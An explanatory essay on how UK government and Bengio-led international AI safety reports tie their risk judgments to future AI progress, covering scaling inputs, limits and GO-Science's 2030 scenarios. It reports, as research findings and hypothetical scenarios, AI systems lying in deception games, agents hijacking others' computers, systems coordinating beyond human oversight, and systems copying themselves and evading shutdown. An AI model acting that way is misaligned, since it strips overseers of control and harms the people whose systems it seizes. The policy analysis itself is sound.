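# How government and international AI risk reports make their judgments depend on future AI progress

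## The reports and the kind of judgment they make

Since late 2023, governments have commissioned public reports on what the most advanced AI systems can do, what harm they could cause, and how the answers might change as the technology improves. The UK government began with a discussion paper on "frontier AI", its term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. A larger international report followed, written by a team of independent experts under Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner. Both reports describe what could go wrong if AI keeps improving and outline several speeds at which it might improve, but neither gives an overall probability of catastrophe.

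### The documents, 2023 to 2026

The UK government published *Frontier AI* (2023) on 25 October 2023 to inform the talks at the AI Safety Summit, which it hosted at Bletchley Park shortly afterwards. Its announcement, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, listed two other papers: a security assessment of generative AI up to 2025, which drew partly on intelligence, and a paper by the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which brings scientific advice to ministers. The GO-Science paper is Annex A, *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023). GO-Science also wrote a set of scenarios for 2030 to inform the summit, but the government published them only in April 2025, as the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report (Annex C)*. GO-Science consulted more than 70 experts across its two papers, but it warns that it worked fast and may have missed evidence or perspectives as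 a result.

The discussion paper "does not represent a policy position of HMG" (His Majesty's Government), and Annex A carries a similar disclaimer under its title. The paper also doesn't commit its eight outside reviewers, including Bengio, who only commented on it. However, the UK government does state a belief of its own in the introduction, that AI risk needs more research. It also explains there that the paper concentrates on evidence for risks, even though some experts think some of those risks are overstated. The paper is best read as a case for research, with evidence selected to support it.

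At Bletchley, 30 nations agreed to build a shared scientific account of the same subject. As host, the UK commissioned Bengio to deliver it and supplied a secretariat from its AI Safety Institute, according to the UK government's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), was ready in May 2024 for the next summit, in Seoul, and credits 75 experts. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025, ahead of the AI Action Summit in Paris, and credits 96. Both reports cover only general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many different kinds of task.

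Work on the full edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI shared test results for a new model, o3, which did far better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a Chair's note asking readers to keep in mind, with every risk assessment in the text, that AI had gained capabilities since the writing ended. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) added a *First Key Update* in October, on capabilities and what they imply for risk, and a *Second Key Update* in November, on safeguards. They argued that the field was moving too fast for one report a year, as the news site Transformer recounts in *Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

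The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026 for the AI Impact Summit in India, with more than 100 contributors. It narrows the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and drops topics such as bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. To give more specific accounts of the future than the first edition, it draws on new research by the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters, and by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 2026 paper on AI trajectories supplied scenarios of progress up to 2030.

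In June, the UK government's GO-Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which updates its 2023 scenarios and is again "not a statement of policy". The government says the five scenarios help policymakers test assumptions and make plans that hold up across different futures.

### The rules behind the wording

The international reports have a set of written rules, which explain much of how the reports read. The UK government published the rules in February 2024 as the principles and procedures of the *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), and said at the time that it had looked to similar bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

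Thirty governments, the United Nations and the European Union each nominated a member of an Expert Advisory Panel, and the OECD joined them for the first full edition. The panel comments on drafts but cannot block them. The Chair decides the scope, picks the writers and settles the final wording. If panel members disagree about the content, he and the secretariat look for consensus, and he decides the substance if they find none. A member who still objects to the near-final text can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. The interim report has a section for such objections at the back, titled "Differing views".

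Writers must also state where experts agree and where they disagree, and give the reasons for any disagreement. Much of the reports' characteristic phrasing comes from this rule. For example, Bengio reported in 2024 that some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely course, while others considered extremely rapid progress possible or likely. He did not try to average the two views. The rule allows writers to give a best estimate, but it makes it natural to report the disagreement instead.

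A third requirement is neutrality on policy, which means the reports may not recommend policies. Transformer noted that when Bengio argued at the 2026 launch that an international agreement is in countries' rational interest, he spoke as a researcher and not as Chair. The rule also affects the forecasts, though less obviously. The interim report and the first full edition both accept that regulation will influence how fast AI advances, but they don't explore how. The futures they describe therefore leave out one influence on AI progress that governments, their intended readers, control.

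The UK government wrote these rules for the first report and meant to review them before any later one. Its public summary of the rules, last updated in July 2025 while the second edition was under way, still includes the duty to report disagreement and the right to dissent.

Saying that a country "backs" a report overstates what happened. Governments nominated panel members, but every edition carries a disclaimer that the text does not represent, or in the 2026 wording does not necessarily represent, the views of the governments that supported it. The same applies to the Chair's views under the disclaimer, although he bears ultimate responsibility for the text. Bengio and colleagues add that the panel gave only technical feedback and endorses no particular policy.

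Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) count 29 countries that backed the 2026 edition in that limited sense, along with the UN, the OECD and the EU. The countries include China, India, Japan, France, Germany and the UK. The 2025 panel had 30 countries, and the only one to leave was the United States, whose 2025 nominee came from the Department of Commerce. Bengio confirmed at the launch that the US had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to sign the final one; its reasons are unclear. The rules did not require any government to sign the text, but the current edition has no nominee from the country where most of the leading AI companies are based.

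### Conditional and unconditional judgments

Suppose an engineer watching a swollen river says that the road will probably be under water by Friday if the rain keeps up. That is a conditional judgment: a statement of what would follow, or how likely it would be, if some condition held. She can be confident of it with no view at all about the weather. An unconditional probability is a single figure for the flooded road, with every course the weather could take weighted by its likelihood, and to reach it she needs more information. Say she puts the chance of a flood at 90% if the rain continues and 5% if it stops. Then

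P(flood) = 0.90 × P(rain continues) + 0.05 × P(rain stops)

The answer is 73% if the chance of continued rain is 80%, and 22% if that chance is 20%. Two people can share all her beliefs about rivers and still differ by about fifty points because they trust different weather forecasts. A dry week would not show that she was wrong, since her claim can be tested only if the rain continues.

The UK discussion paper gives a short example of this kind of judgment in its section on loss of control, which means a situation in which AI systems operate outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. The UK government writes that today's systems have some basic capabilities that "could, if rapid AI progress continues," serve to increase the systems' own influence and reduce human control.

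The sentence begins with a claim about the present, for which the report gives evidence. One companion chatbot quickly built trust and intimacy with its users. Models could keep up coherent lies in simple deception games, and larger models lied more persuasively. The report adds that such capabilities are not yet enough to pose significant risks, and that some people doubt they ever will be.

The condition sets no number for "rapid" and no end date for "continues", but elsewhere the paper says that recent rapid progress "will likely continue" for several years. The conclusion omits "likely" and says that the trends behind recent growth "will continue".

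The word "could" expresses only a possibility, so even a reader who is certain that progress will continue can't conclude from the two statements that AI systems will probably acquire the means to reduce human control. The engineer's claim was stronger because she gave a figure of 90% along with her "if", whereas here there is no figure for either the condition or the outcome.

Progress is also only one of several conditions. According to the UK paper, an AI system would actively reduce human control only if it were both disposed to do so and capable of succeeding against countermeasures. For the result to be catastrophic, AI systems would also need some control over critical systems, such as military or financial ones. A person could therefore accept the sentence in full, expect very fast progress, and still think the danger small. In the interim international report, Bengio likewise observes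 that experts often disagree about AI risks in general because they differ on what steps society will take and how well those steps will work, as well as on how fast AI will progress.

### How developers train a model, and what scaling is

Whether rapid progress continues depends on what drives it, and understanding that requires knowing how developers build these systems. A large language model is a huge collection of adjustable numbers, hundreds of billions in the systems the UK paper discusses, used to predict the next word in a passage of text. In the first phase, pre-training, the model processes millions or billions of documents, predicting each word from the ones before it. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next word, then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the right word would have scored higher. The predictions start out random, but by the end the model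 is much better than people at predicting the next word. It has also picked up abilities that nobody programmed into it, such as translating between languages or writing working code.

The second phase is fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on carefully chosen examples, either to make it good at a specialised task or to steer its behaviour towards what they and their users want. In 2023, models learned most of their core abilities during pre-training, which used the vast majority of the compute (the calculations that go into a model).

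Scaling means improving models by training them with more compute and data. Developers favour it because its results are predictable. Researchers have found regularities, known as scaling laws, that link a model's error at next-word prediction to the compute and data used to train it. At the time of the UK report, these had held over many orders of magnitude. A company can therefore estimate how well a much larger model will predict text before paying to train it. Separately, better algorithms reduce the compute and data needed to reach the same performance.

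The scaling laws describe prediction error, which developers treat as a useful indicator because average scores across many tests also rise fairly steadily with compute. But the concern is about specific abilities, which are harder to predict. In 2023, developers could not reliably tell in advance which new capabilities a larger model would gain, and users often discovered unanticipated abilities after release. Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly once models passed a certain size, though researchers dispute how to interpret those cases. Even if we knew exactly how much compute would go into the models of 2030, we would still not know whether they could, for example, break into a well-defended computer network.

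Extra compute now helps after training as well as during it. The UK report already described cheap ways to improve a finished model, including better prompts, tools such as a web browser, and "scaffolds", programs that let a model act as an agent by planning and carrying out a task step by step. In the 2025 edition, Bengio added inference scaling, which means letting a trained model spend more computation on a problem, for example by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that improvements increasingly came from techniques applied after initial training, although more compute in initial training continued to help. "Scaling" in the later reports therefore covers both the compute used to build a model and the compute used to run it, and one can keep growing while the other stalls.

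## What has to continue for AI progress to continue

In Annex A, the UK government judges it "almost certain" that frontier models will get more capable over the next few years, provided that their creators still have the data, compute, funding and skills they need. Meeting all four of these requirements is a demanding condition.

For capability to rise at a steady pace, those inputs must keep multiplying. In the 2025 edition, Bengio reports that capabilities rise roughly with the logarithm of the compute a model spends on an answer, and that training compute shows a similar trend. On a logarithmic curve, going from 1 unit of compute to 10 brings the same improvement as going from 10 to 100. A developer who trained every new model with the same resources, however large, would soon get no further gain from scale.

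The reports estimate how fast the inputs had been growing, expressed here as yearly multiples:

| Input | UK government, 2023 | Bengio, 2024 | Bengio, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 6x | 4x | 4x |
| Training data | over 1.5x | 2.5x | 2.5x |
| Efficiency of training algorithms | about 2x | 1.5x to 3x | 3x |
| Hardware efficiency | no figure | 1.3x | 1.3x |
| Energy for training | no figure | 3x | 3x |

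### Compute, and the money that buys it

The UK government reports that training compute grew 55 million-fold in the decade to 2023, from systems that a single researcher could train for a few pounds to systems that cost companies many millions. This works out to roughly sixfold growth each year.

At Bengio's rate of 4x a year, growth over a decade would be only about a million-fold. The figures probably differ because they compare different models. The 4x rate describes the average notable model. But in the interim report, Bengio also compares the average notable model of 2010 with the largest model of 2023 that has a published figure, and finds a ten billion-fold increase, which is again about 5.9 times a year over 13 years. I expect any comparison of small early systems with the largest models of 2023 to give a high rate, so 4x is probably the better guide to the trend.

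Most of this growth came from spending. The compute that a dollar buys grew by a factor of about 1.35 a year, according to the 2025 edition, so budgets must have roughly tripled each year to account for the rest. In 2023 the UK government put the total development cost of the most capable models in the tens of millions of pounds, and expected it to reach hundreds of millions or even billions.

Whether companies can keep tripling their budgets depends partly on how well the larger models perform. In the interim report, Bengio judged that the big technology companies had enough cash to scale up their latest training runs by 100 to 1,000 times, and that going further might be hard to finance. Investors might pay for another round if the larger models turned out to be much better, but if the models disappointed, funding could run out while chips and electricity were still plentiful. In February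 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited hundreds of billions of dollars in announced data-centre investments, which they described as a bet by developers that compute would stay important.

### The projections to 2030 and the physical limits

In May 2024, Bengio projected that if recent trends continued, some models at the end of 2026 would use 40 to 100 times the training compute of the largest models published in 2023, with training methods 3 to 20 times more efficient. In the 2025 edition, Bengio projected roughly 100 times the 2023 compute by the end of 2026 and 10,000 times by 2030. The 2025 projections work out to growth of about 4.6 times a year over the three years to 2026, and about 3.7 times a year over the seven years to 2030.

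Both projections extend the existing trend, and the difference between those two rates does not indicate a predicted slowdown. Bengio rounded both projections to powers of ten, whereas growth of exactly 4x a year would give 64-fold after three years and about 16,000-fold after seven. If "by 2030" means six years instead of seven, the longer projection also works out at 4.6x a year.

Bengio separately considers four physical limits that could prevent the world from supplying that much compute. This assessment relies heavily on a single analysis, by Sevilla and colleagues (2024), which has very wide error bars.

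**Power.** The 2025 estimate is that the largest training run in 2030 will need 1 to 5 gigawatts. The chips in a run are usually close together, so one local grid has to supply them, and new transmission lines in the US take years to plan, approve and build. Bengio still thought that energy would probably not stop the trend before the end of the decade, but his estimate had become much more optimistic within a year. In the interim report, he estimated that a site with nearly 1 gigawatt could power a run about 100 times the size of the one that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. To power a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's with 5 gigawatts, developers would need far more efficient chips, longer runs, or both.

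**Chips.** A new chip factory takes three to five years to build, so supply responds slowly to demand. Even so, Bengio reports that manufacturers could make enough chips by 2030 for a training run 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's, ten times as large as the trend requires. The leading companies have some slack partly because a single company may own 10% to 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips, and can keep growing for a while by taking a larger share.

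**Communication between chips.** In a large training run, many thousands of chips working on one model must constantly exchange results. Adding chips increases the amount of data to move, and each training step takes some minimum time however many chips share the work. By some estimates, these delays make training runs impossible somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million times the size of GPT-4's. The trend reaches the bottom of that range in 2030. Bengio adds that new techniques, or even simple workarounds, might raise the limit.

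**Data.** By 2030, developers may use up the text that people have written on the internet. This limit is the hardest to estimate because developers have several ways around it.

The 2025 edition concludes that scaling at the current pace is likely to be feasible until about 2030 and more likely to become infeasible after that. The UK government reached much the same view in 2023. It wrote that keeping up the growth of compute and data past 2030 would probably require new approaches, because developers would have to spend hundreds of billions of pounds on one training run and find good data beyond what is readily available online. It also said that better algorithms might reduce the need for compute enough that compute would no longer be the limit.

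Money may run short before hardware does. If a dollar buys 1.35 times as much compute each year as the year before, a training run 10,000 times larger after seven years costs about 1,200 times as much. That is slightly more than Bengio thought the richest companies could cover from their own reserves, so the last part of the projection depends on AI earning a lot of money, or on investors believing it will.

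### How long the data lasts

A larger model needs more training data to make good use of its size. In 2017, developers trained the original Transformer, the design most leading models are still based on, on about two billion tokens (words or parts of words). In 2023, the largest datasets had over three trillion.

Growth estimates differ more for data than for any other input. The UK government's minimum rate is 50% a year, which comes to about 58-fold over a decade. Bengio's rate is 2.5-fold a year, which comes to nearly 10,000-fold. If the world has ten times as much usable text as developers now use, it would last almost six years at the UK government's rate and two and a half at Bengio's.

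In the interim report, Bengio says developers can stretch the supply of text by training on it several times. Four passes help about as much as having four times the data, but further passes help less. With data use growing 2.5x a year, four passes would make the supply last roughly 18 months longer. Training on computer code also improves models' performance on ordinary language, by about as much as doubling the language data.

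Developers can also train on images, audio and video. In the 2025 edition, Bengio cites estimates that this data could support training runs between a thousand and ten million times the size of GPT-4's. The low end is a tenth of the size projected for 2030. The range is wide because nobody knows how much training on one kind of data helps a model with another.

The remaining option is synthetic data, which AI systems generate themselves. It works well in mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and discard wrong ones. It is much less clear that it works where checking is slow, as in medical research, where confirming a result can take months or years of experiments. Some researchers also find that careless training on AI output makes models worse, though others think that filtering the output or mixing in human data solves the problem. If synthetic data works only in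 subjects where answers are easy to check, a data shortage would make progress more uneven across subjects without ending it.

### Better algorithms

The UK government cites research finding that better training algorithms roughly halved the compute needed for vision and language models each year. For language models, Bengio gives a halving time of about eight months since 2012, an efficiency gain of nearly 3x a year, but warns that the estimate is quite uncertain.

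These gains multiply with the growth in compute. If a developer has four times the compute and each unit goes three times as far, the effect is the same as twelve times the compute with the old methods. The UK government's figures, about 6x and about 2x, also multiply to about 12x, but the agreement is partly luck because the sources disagree on both factors. With the lower algorithmic estimate from 2024, the product is only 6x a year.

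Most of the improvement has been incremental. Bengio saw no sign in 2024 that it was slowing, although he said returns might diminish. Major conceptual breakthroughs are rare, and nobody can forecast them from past trends. The Transformer was probably the last one before the interim report. A new breakthrough might also take years to matter. Some innovations pay off fully only in very large training runs, so researchers could miss them in small experiments. Developers would also have to adapt their hardware and software to use them.

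### Improvements after training, and compute spent on answers

According to the interim report, many cheap techniques for improving a finished model raised its score on a given test as much as using more than five times the training compute would have, and some as much as using more than twenty times. If training compute grows 4x a year, that is equivalent to between one and two years of scaling. Developers can't simply add these gains together, though, because they apply to particular tests.

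The 2025 and 2026 editions put more emphasis on the compute a model uses when it answers. The main example was OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. The model wrote out its reasoning in steps, called a "chain of thought", before answering, and OpenAI trained it on these chains according to which ones had succeeded. It then matched experts with doctorates on a set of difficult science questions. Bengio described this approach as a possible second route to progress if bigger training runs stopped producing enough improvement.

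By October 2025, Bengio and colleagues were highlighting new training techniques that teach systems to reason step by step. As an example of the results, their 2026 edition reports that in 2025 reasoning systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a human gold medallist.

Having models reason for longer has its own limits. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over every user, but pays for longer reasoning with every answer. Returns are logarithmic here too, so each step in ability costs several times more than the last. But prices for a given level of performance have fallen quickly. A million words from GPT-3 cost about $25 in 2022, and an equally capable model produced them for almost $1 a year later. Subject matter may be a deeper limit, since the clearest gains are in mathematics, logic and structured science questions, where developers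 can verify each step and reward the model for getting it right. Reasoning systems can also go wrong by writing irrelevant or repetitive chains of thought.

Another technique, distillation, trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", sometimes with as few as 1,000 examples. Bengio and colleagues note that this can't directly advance the frontier, because the stronger model has to exist first. The reports usually use "progress" to mean progress at the frontier. Even if that stopped, distillation could keep spreading dangerous abilities to more people for some time.

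### AI's help with AI research

In 2023 the UK government said that AI systems were already helping researchers write code, create training data and improve the design of models. It warned that more automation could speed up progress significantly and leave less time to prepare for the risks. Unlike the supply of electricity or chips, this help grows as AI improves, which speeds up research further.

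In an experiment described in the 2025 edition, researchers gave AI agents built on 2024 models the same AI research-engineering tasks as expert human engineers. The agents did better when given two hours or less, but the humans did better when given eight. Bengio notes that automating engineering would matter because it takes up the largest share of the time in AI research, but that the effect on the overall pace had received little study.

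Automating engineering wouldn't necessarily speed up AI research a lot. If engineering takes 60% of the time in a project and AI reduces this to nothing, the other 40% remains, so the project finishes only 2.5 times as fast, however good AI gets at coding. A runaway acceleration would require AI to take over most of the remaining work too, including choosing what to investigate. Experiments would also still need compute, so the limits on chips, power and money would still apply.

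### Would a limit on one input stop progress?

The UK government argued in 2023 that trouble with any one source of AI progress was unlikely to halt progress as a whole. Recent progress had come from a combination of algorithms, spending, hardware and post-training enhancements, and each of these can improve AI on its own.

This seems right, but it only rules out a halt. If training compute stopped growing, better algorithms would still multiply effective compute by three each year on Bengio's figures, compared with twelve before. If capability grows with the logarithm of effective compute, it would then improve at a bit under half its former speed, or closer to a quarter on the UK government's figures. A government that had planned for the recent pace would have two to four times as long to prepare for the same advances.

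The inputs are also less independent than the argument requires, so a single bottleneck could slow several of them at once. Compute depends on money, which depends on results. Bengio points out that if developers could no longer scale up their training, they might also find better post-training methods more slowly. A shortage of compute would also make it harder to test algorithms that work only at large scale.

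In Annex A, the UK government gives four ways in which the current approach could falter:

- Compute becomes scarce, even for the leading laboratories.
- The scaling laws reach a plateau.
- The laboratories run out of high-quality training data.
- People and businesses adopt AI more slowly, or less widely, than expected.

GO-Science judges in Annex A that any one of these would be enough to make the approach of scaling up current systems falter. This is compatible with the discussion paper's claim that no single limit is likely to stop progress, because that claim is about AI progress as a whole. If scaling failed, the discussion paper's claim would depend on developers finding another approach.

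Unlike the other items in the list, weak adoption would affect what a model can do indirectly, by leaving developers with less money and less user data. Annex A notes that the data users generate is valuable for improving models. If the scaling laws plateaued, developers could have all the compute, data and money they wanted and still get little in return.

### Whether scaling is enough

The experts GO-Science consulted held two broad views on what continued AI progress requires, with some people in between. One is that more compute, with the data and funding to match, will keep delivering the breakthroughs needed for higher-level abilities, using the existing architecture. The other is that scaling inevitably has limits, and developers will need significant technical advances in architecture and algorithms, along with better hardware, just to maintain the pace. Both views assume that no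 outside intervention changes how developers work.

In the interim report, Bengio attributes the disagreement to how people interpret past progress. Those who trust scaling point to the failures it has already fixed. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, could rarely write a coherent paragraph, and its successors improved enormously with much the same methods. Sceptics reply that current systems still lack essential parts of intelligence, such as causal reasoning, common sense, the ability to form abstractions from little data, and a flexible model of how the world works. They think the improvement is mostly better imitation and that further scaling will not produce understanding.

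Sceptics can cite several experiments. Bengio reports that a preview version of o1 lost 17.5% in accuracy when researchers added obviously irrelevant sentences to primary-school maths problems. On problems with more steps, models' error rates grew faster than they would have if each step carried the same risk of a mistake. And a model that had learned that Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany couldn't always correctly answer who the ninth Chancellor was. But models had also solved hard mathematics problems whose solutions were not in their training data, which is hard to explain by memory alone. Bengio sensibly points out that a model can both memorise and reason, so evidence of one is not evidence against the other.

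Annex A warns that companies have a commercial incentive to maintain interest in their chosen technology, and that this very likely influences what they say about it. Independent experts usually can't inspect the models from the inside, so the companies with this incentive also have the best access.

In late 2024, OpenAI's o3 did very well on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach. Abstraction was one of the abilities that sceptics had said scaling would not provide, so the result counts against anyone who expected the limitations to last for a long time. It is weaker evidence that scaling alone is enough, because the gains came from a new way to train and run models as well as from more compute. The result did not settle the matter, since either side could cite it as support.

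I think the dispute matters less for the condition "if progress continues" than it first appears. If developers find new techniques about as fast as they need them, progress continues on both views. But progress that depends on new techniques is harder to predict than progress that depends on compute, because nobody can plan when a discovery will happen, while growth in compute follows from orders for chips and data centres that outsiders can count years ahead.

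### From prediction error to useful abilities

Even if the inputs keep growing, several steps separate them from abilities that matter. More compute has to reduce prediction error, lower error has to raise test scores, and higher scores have to mean that the model can do something in the world.

The link from compute to prediction error has the strongest evidence. By 2025, scaling laws had held across million-fold to billion-fold increases in training compute. But they are patterns in data that no established theory guarantees, and the projection to 2030 extends well beyond the range in which researchers first measured them. Bengio found no scientific demonstration that the main laws had broken down, despite repeated news reports that they had.

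The link between prediction error and average test scores is also fairly steady, but it occasionally reverses. Researchers call it inverse scaling when a larger model does worse than a smaller one. For example, when asked to finish a famous phrase with a new ending, the larger model is more likely to give the familiar ending it has memorised. Some of these reversals disappear in still larger models.

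Much of the dispute about individual abilities is over those that seem to appear suddenly. Researchers call an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, although nobody designed it in. A common example is adding large numbers, which models failed at until they reached a certain size, after which they could do it accurately when prompted to work step by step. If dangerous abilities appear this way, a developer could train a slightly larger model and be surprised by what it can do.

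Several researchers think that the suddenness comes from how the tests are scored. If a sum has a ten-digit answer and is marked correct only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right half the time will answer correctly about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% accuracy per digit it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% about 60%. The model gets better at digits gradually, but on a chart of correct answers the ability seems to appear suddenly. Bengio reports that some abilities appear more gradually and predictably when researchers use more continuous measures, like accuracy per digit.

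Other experts question whether the abilities are new. In Annex A, the UK government cites early experiments that suggest models were following instructions and matching patterns from their training data. Part of the disagreement is about the word "emergent", which some researchers reserve for abilities that appear suddenly and others use for any ability that comes with scale without deliberate design.

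The objection about scoring is a good one, but it is only partly reassuring, because many real tasks need the whole answer to be right. A program that is 90% correct may not run, and a slight improvement in the code may give an attacker one that does. Usefulness then jumps even if the underlying skill improved smoothly. A smoother measure helps with forecasting only if somebody identifies the right one beforehand and knows what level the task requires. By 2025 researchers had made some progress on predicting these abilities, but their predictions were far less precise than those of the scaling laws.

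The final step, judging real-world usefulness from test scores, is also unreliable. Models sometimes do well because the questions were in their training data, and tests of short, tidy problems don't show how well a model handles long, messy ones. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap" and say that pre-release results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. When their 2026 edition appeared, leading models could answer expert-level science questions but had trouble counting the objects in a picture or recovering from a basic mistake in a long task. In 2023, the UK government had stressed the opposite error, that pre-release tests often miss abilities that users later discover. Correcting a forecast for one of these errors may therefore make the other worse.

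## The UK government's scenarios for 2030

The evidence on chips, data, money and algorithms does not support a single forecast of what AI will be able to do in 2030. In 2023, the science advisers at GO-Science instead wrote five scenarios, which are consistent accounts of plausible futures that officials can use for planning without treating any of them as a prediction. In June 2026 they replaced these with five new ones. In both sets, the speed of AI progress varies together with other factors, such as who has access to the technology and how well people can control it. Comparing the scenarios therefore gives some idea of how far GO-Science thinks harm depends on progress itself.

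### How GO-Science built the 2023 scenarios

The Government Office for Science combined expert workshops with morphological analysis, a technique for working out which combinations of uncertain factors could plausibly occur together. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes the full method.

The team began by asking what would shape AI up to 2030. It considered some developments fairly certain, and assumed them in the background of every scenario. For example, it expected frontier models to keep improving for a few years, and a few companies to stay at or close to the frontier. It then listed 27 factors that were both important and highly uncertain, and sorted them into five groups, which it called critical uncertainties:

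- **Capability:** what AI systems can do, and how quickly they improve.
- **Ownership, access and constraints:** who controls the systems, who can use them, and whether chips or data run short.
- **Safety:** whether people can control AI systems, understand them and align them with society's values.
- **Level and distribution of use:** how much people and businesses use AI, and what for.
- **Geopolitical context:** whether countries cooperate or come into conflict.

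For each of these, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. At the low end of capability, AI improves gradually and only responds to requests, with a person overseeing it. At the high end, developers have built an early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is at least as good as people at most cognitive tasks. This AI acts without human input, improves itself and can set its own goals. At the high end of safety, protective measures keep pace with new models, and operators use AI in critical systems only where they have good reason to trust it. At the low end, safety work falls behind, but operators still use AI in some critical systems because it is useful.

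Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 possible futures. To shorten the list, the team tested every outcome against every other for consistency. There are 40 pairs of outcomes from different uncertainties, and each pair occurs in eight of the 32 futures, so rejecting one pair removes a quarter of them. The team kept the combination of very capable AI and safe AI, which appears in one of the final scenarios.

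The consistency test left 13 futures. Experts then voted on them to help identify five that were diverse and interesting enough to be useful. Up to this point, the team had allowed only two outcomes per uncertainty, which it admits was unrealistic. It restored the lost detail when it turned the five futures into full narratives, which is why the published scores run from 1 to 5.

GO-Science gave no likelihood for any scenario. The experts chose the scenarios for variety, so the number that share a feature doesn't show how likely that feature is. Two of the five scenarios have the maximum capability score, for example, but this doesn't mean that GO-Science saw a 40% chance of such AI by 2030. It called a scenario plausible if the experts generally felt that it could happen, which is a fairly weak standard.

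### The five futures of 2023

The capability descriptions below come from the summary in Annex A, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023). The scores come from the full report, which is dated January 2024 but came out in 2025.

| Scenario | What the most advanced AI can do by 2030 | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Agents plan and complete complex tasks, learning new skills and software as they go | 5 | 1 |
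| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Fairly narrow systems automate work in many fields, including physical work | 4 | 5 |
| AI "Wild West" | Systems clone voices and produce long videos and text that pass for human work | 3 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | One system can complete almost any cognitive task without training for it | 5 | 4 |
| AI Disappoints | Systems write better than in 2023 but still make factual mistakes and struggle with multi-step tasks | 1 | 4 |

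In Unpredictable Advanced AI, open-source developers outside the big laboratories make the breakthrough by combining several AI systems and tools into agents that make their own plans. The agents pursue their goals regardless of collateral damage, and sometimes hijack other people's data and computers to complete a task. Developers release them with few safeguards, so anyone can misuse them. By 2030, intelligence services are becoming aware of terrorist groups that are trying to use the agents to develop biological weapons.

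AI in the Wild West scenario is much less capable, but the harm is still widespread. Criminals commit fraud with cloned voices and faces, and hostile states use the same tools for espionage and political interference. The mainstream companies have fairly effective safeguards, but there are too many other systems, from too many suppliers, for the authorities to monitor.

AI can do considerable harm even in a scenario with a high safety score. AI Disrupts the Workforce has the best safety score of the five scenarios, yet unemployment and poverty rise in it. Users regard the systems as technically safe because they mostly do what their operators expect. However, companies rush to use them in decisions about people without effective checks for bias.

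In AI Disappoints, slow progress gives safety researchers time to make several breakthroughs. Investors lose interest and many businesses struggle to use AI at all. Some people still suffer from deliberate misuse or inaccurate automated decisions.

These scenarios don't support a simple rule that more capable AI is more dangerous. Two of them have a capability score of 5, but their safety scores are 1 and 4.

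### The three trajectories and five scenarios of 2026

For the new set, the Government Office for Science kept the critical uncertainties but separated the effect on jobs from the amount of use, which made six instead of five. It also renamed "safety" as "security", which now covers whether AI remains controllable and acts as intended, and how effectively malicious people exploit it. The old category gave more weight to bias and social values, so the scores from the two years are only roughly comparable.

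More importantly, GO-Science now groups the scenarios by how AI capability develops. In its three trajectories, progress slows, continues on current trends or takes off.

If progress slows, AI in 2030 still outperforms experts in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as software engineering and cybersecurity. It writes nearly all code and completes jobs in those fields that would take an experienced person days. But it is worse than skilled people at open-ended work such as setting goals or negotiating, doesn't retain new skills well, and sometimes needs a person to step in. The possible causes of the slowdown are much the same as those Annex A listed in 2023, such as shortages of compute and good data.

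In the scenario where progress continues, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can do most of what a remote worker does. It completes projects that could take an experienced person a month or longer, with only general direction from people. It also does a large share of AI research, though with diminishing returns because compute and good data are running short.

In the take-off trajectory, automated AI research sets off rapid rounds of self-improvement. The leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and pursue goals over any length of time. They coordinate with one another too quickly and in numbers too large for people to oversee directly.

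The difference between continued progress and take-off therefore depends largely on whether shortages of compute and data hold back automated AI research. In 2023, GO-Science listed an "intelligence explosion", in which AI repeatedly improves itself until it exceeds all humans at every task, as a wildcard that was possible but unlikely by 2030. The Take-Off scenario stops a little short of that but involves the same mechanism, and it is now one of the five main scenarios.

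The scores below come from the scenario headings. A few of the report's chart descriptions give slightly different scores. For example, one lists Slow Burn's security score as about 5 instead of 4.

| Scenario | Trajectory | Capability | Security | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Progress slows | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Progress continues | 3 | 5 | 5 |
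| Transformation Economy | Progress continues | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Progress takes off | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The two slow scenarios have almost the same AI but very different levels of danger. In Slow Burn, AI helps defenders find and fix software weaknesses about as fast as attackers can exploit them. Open Frontier has the lowest capability score but is more dangerous. Businesses turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This makes AI cheap and widespread, but users can easily remove the safeguards, and attackers generally stay ahead of defenders. Operators occasionally lose control of a system, and some of these systems gather resources, run in vast numbers of copies and evade attempts to shut them down.

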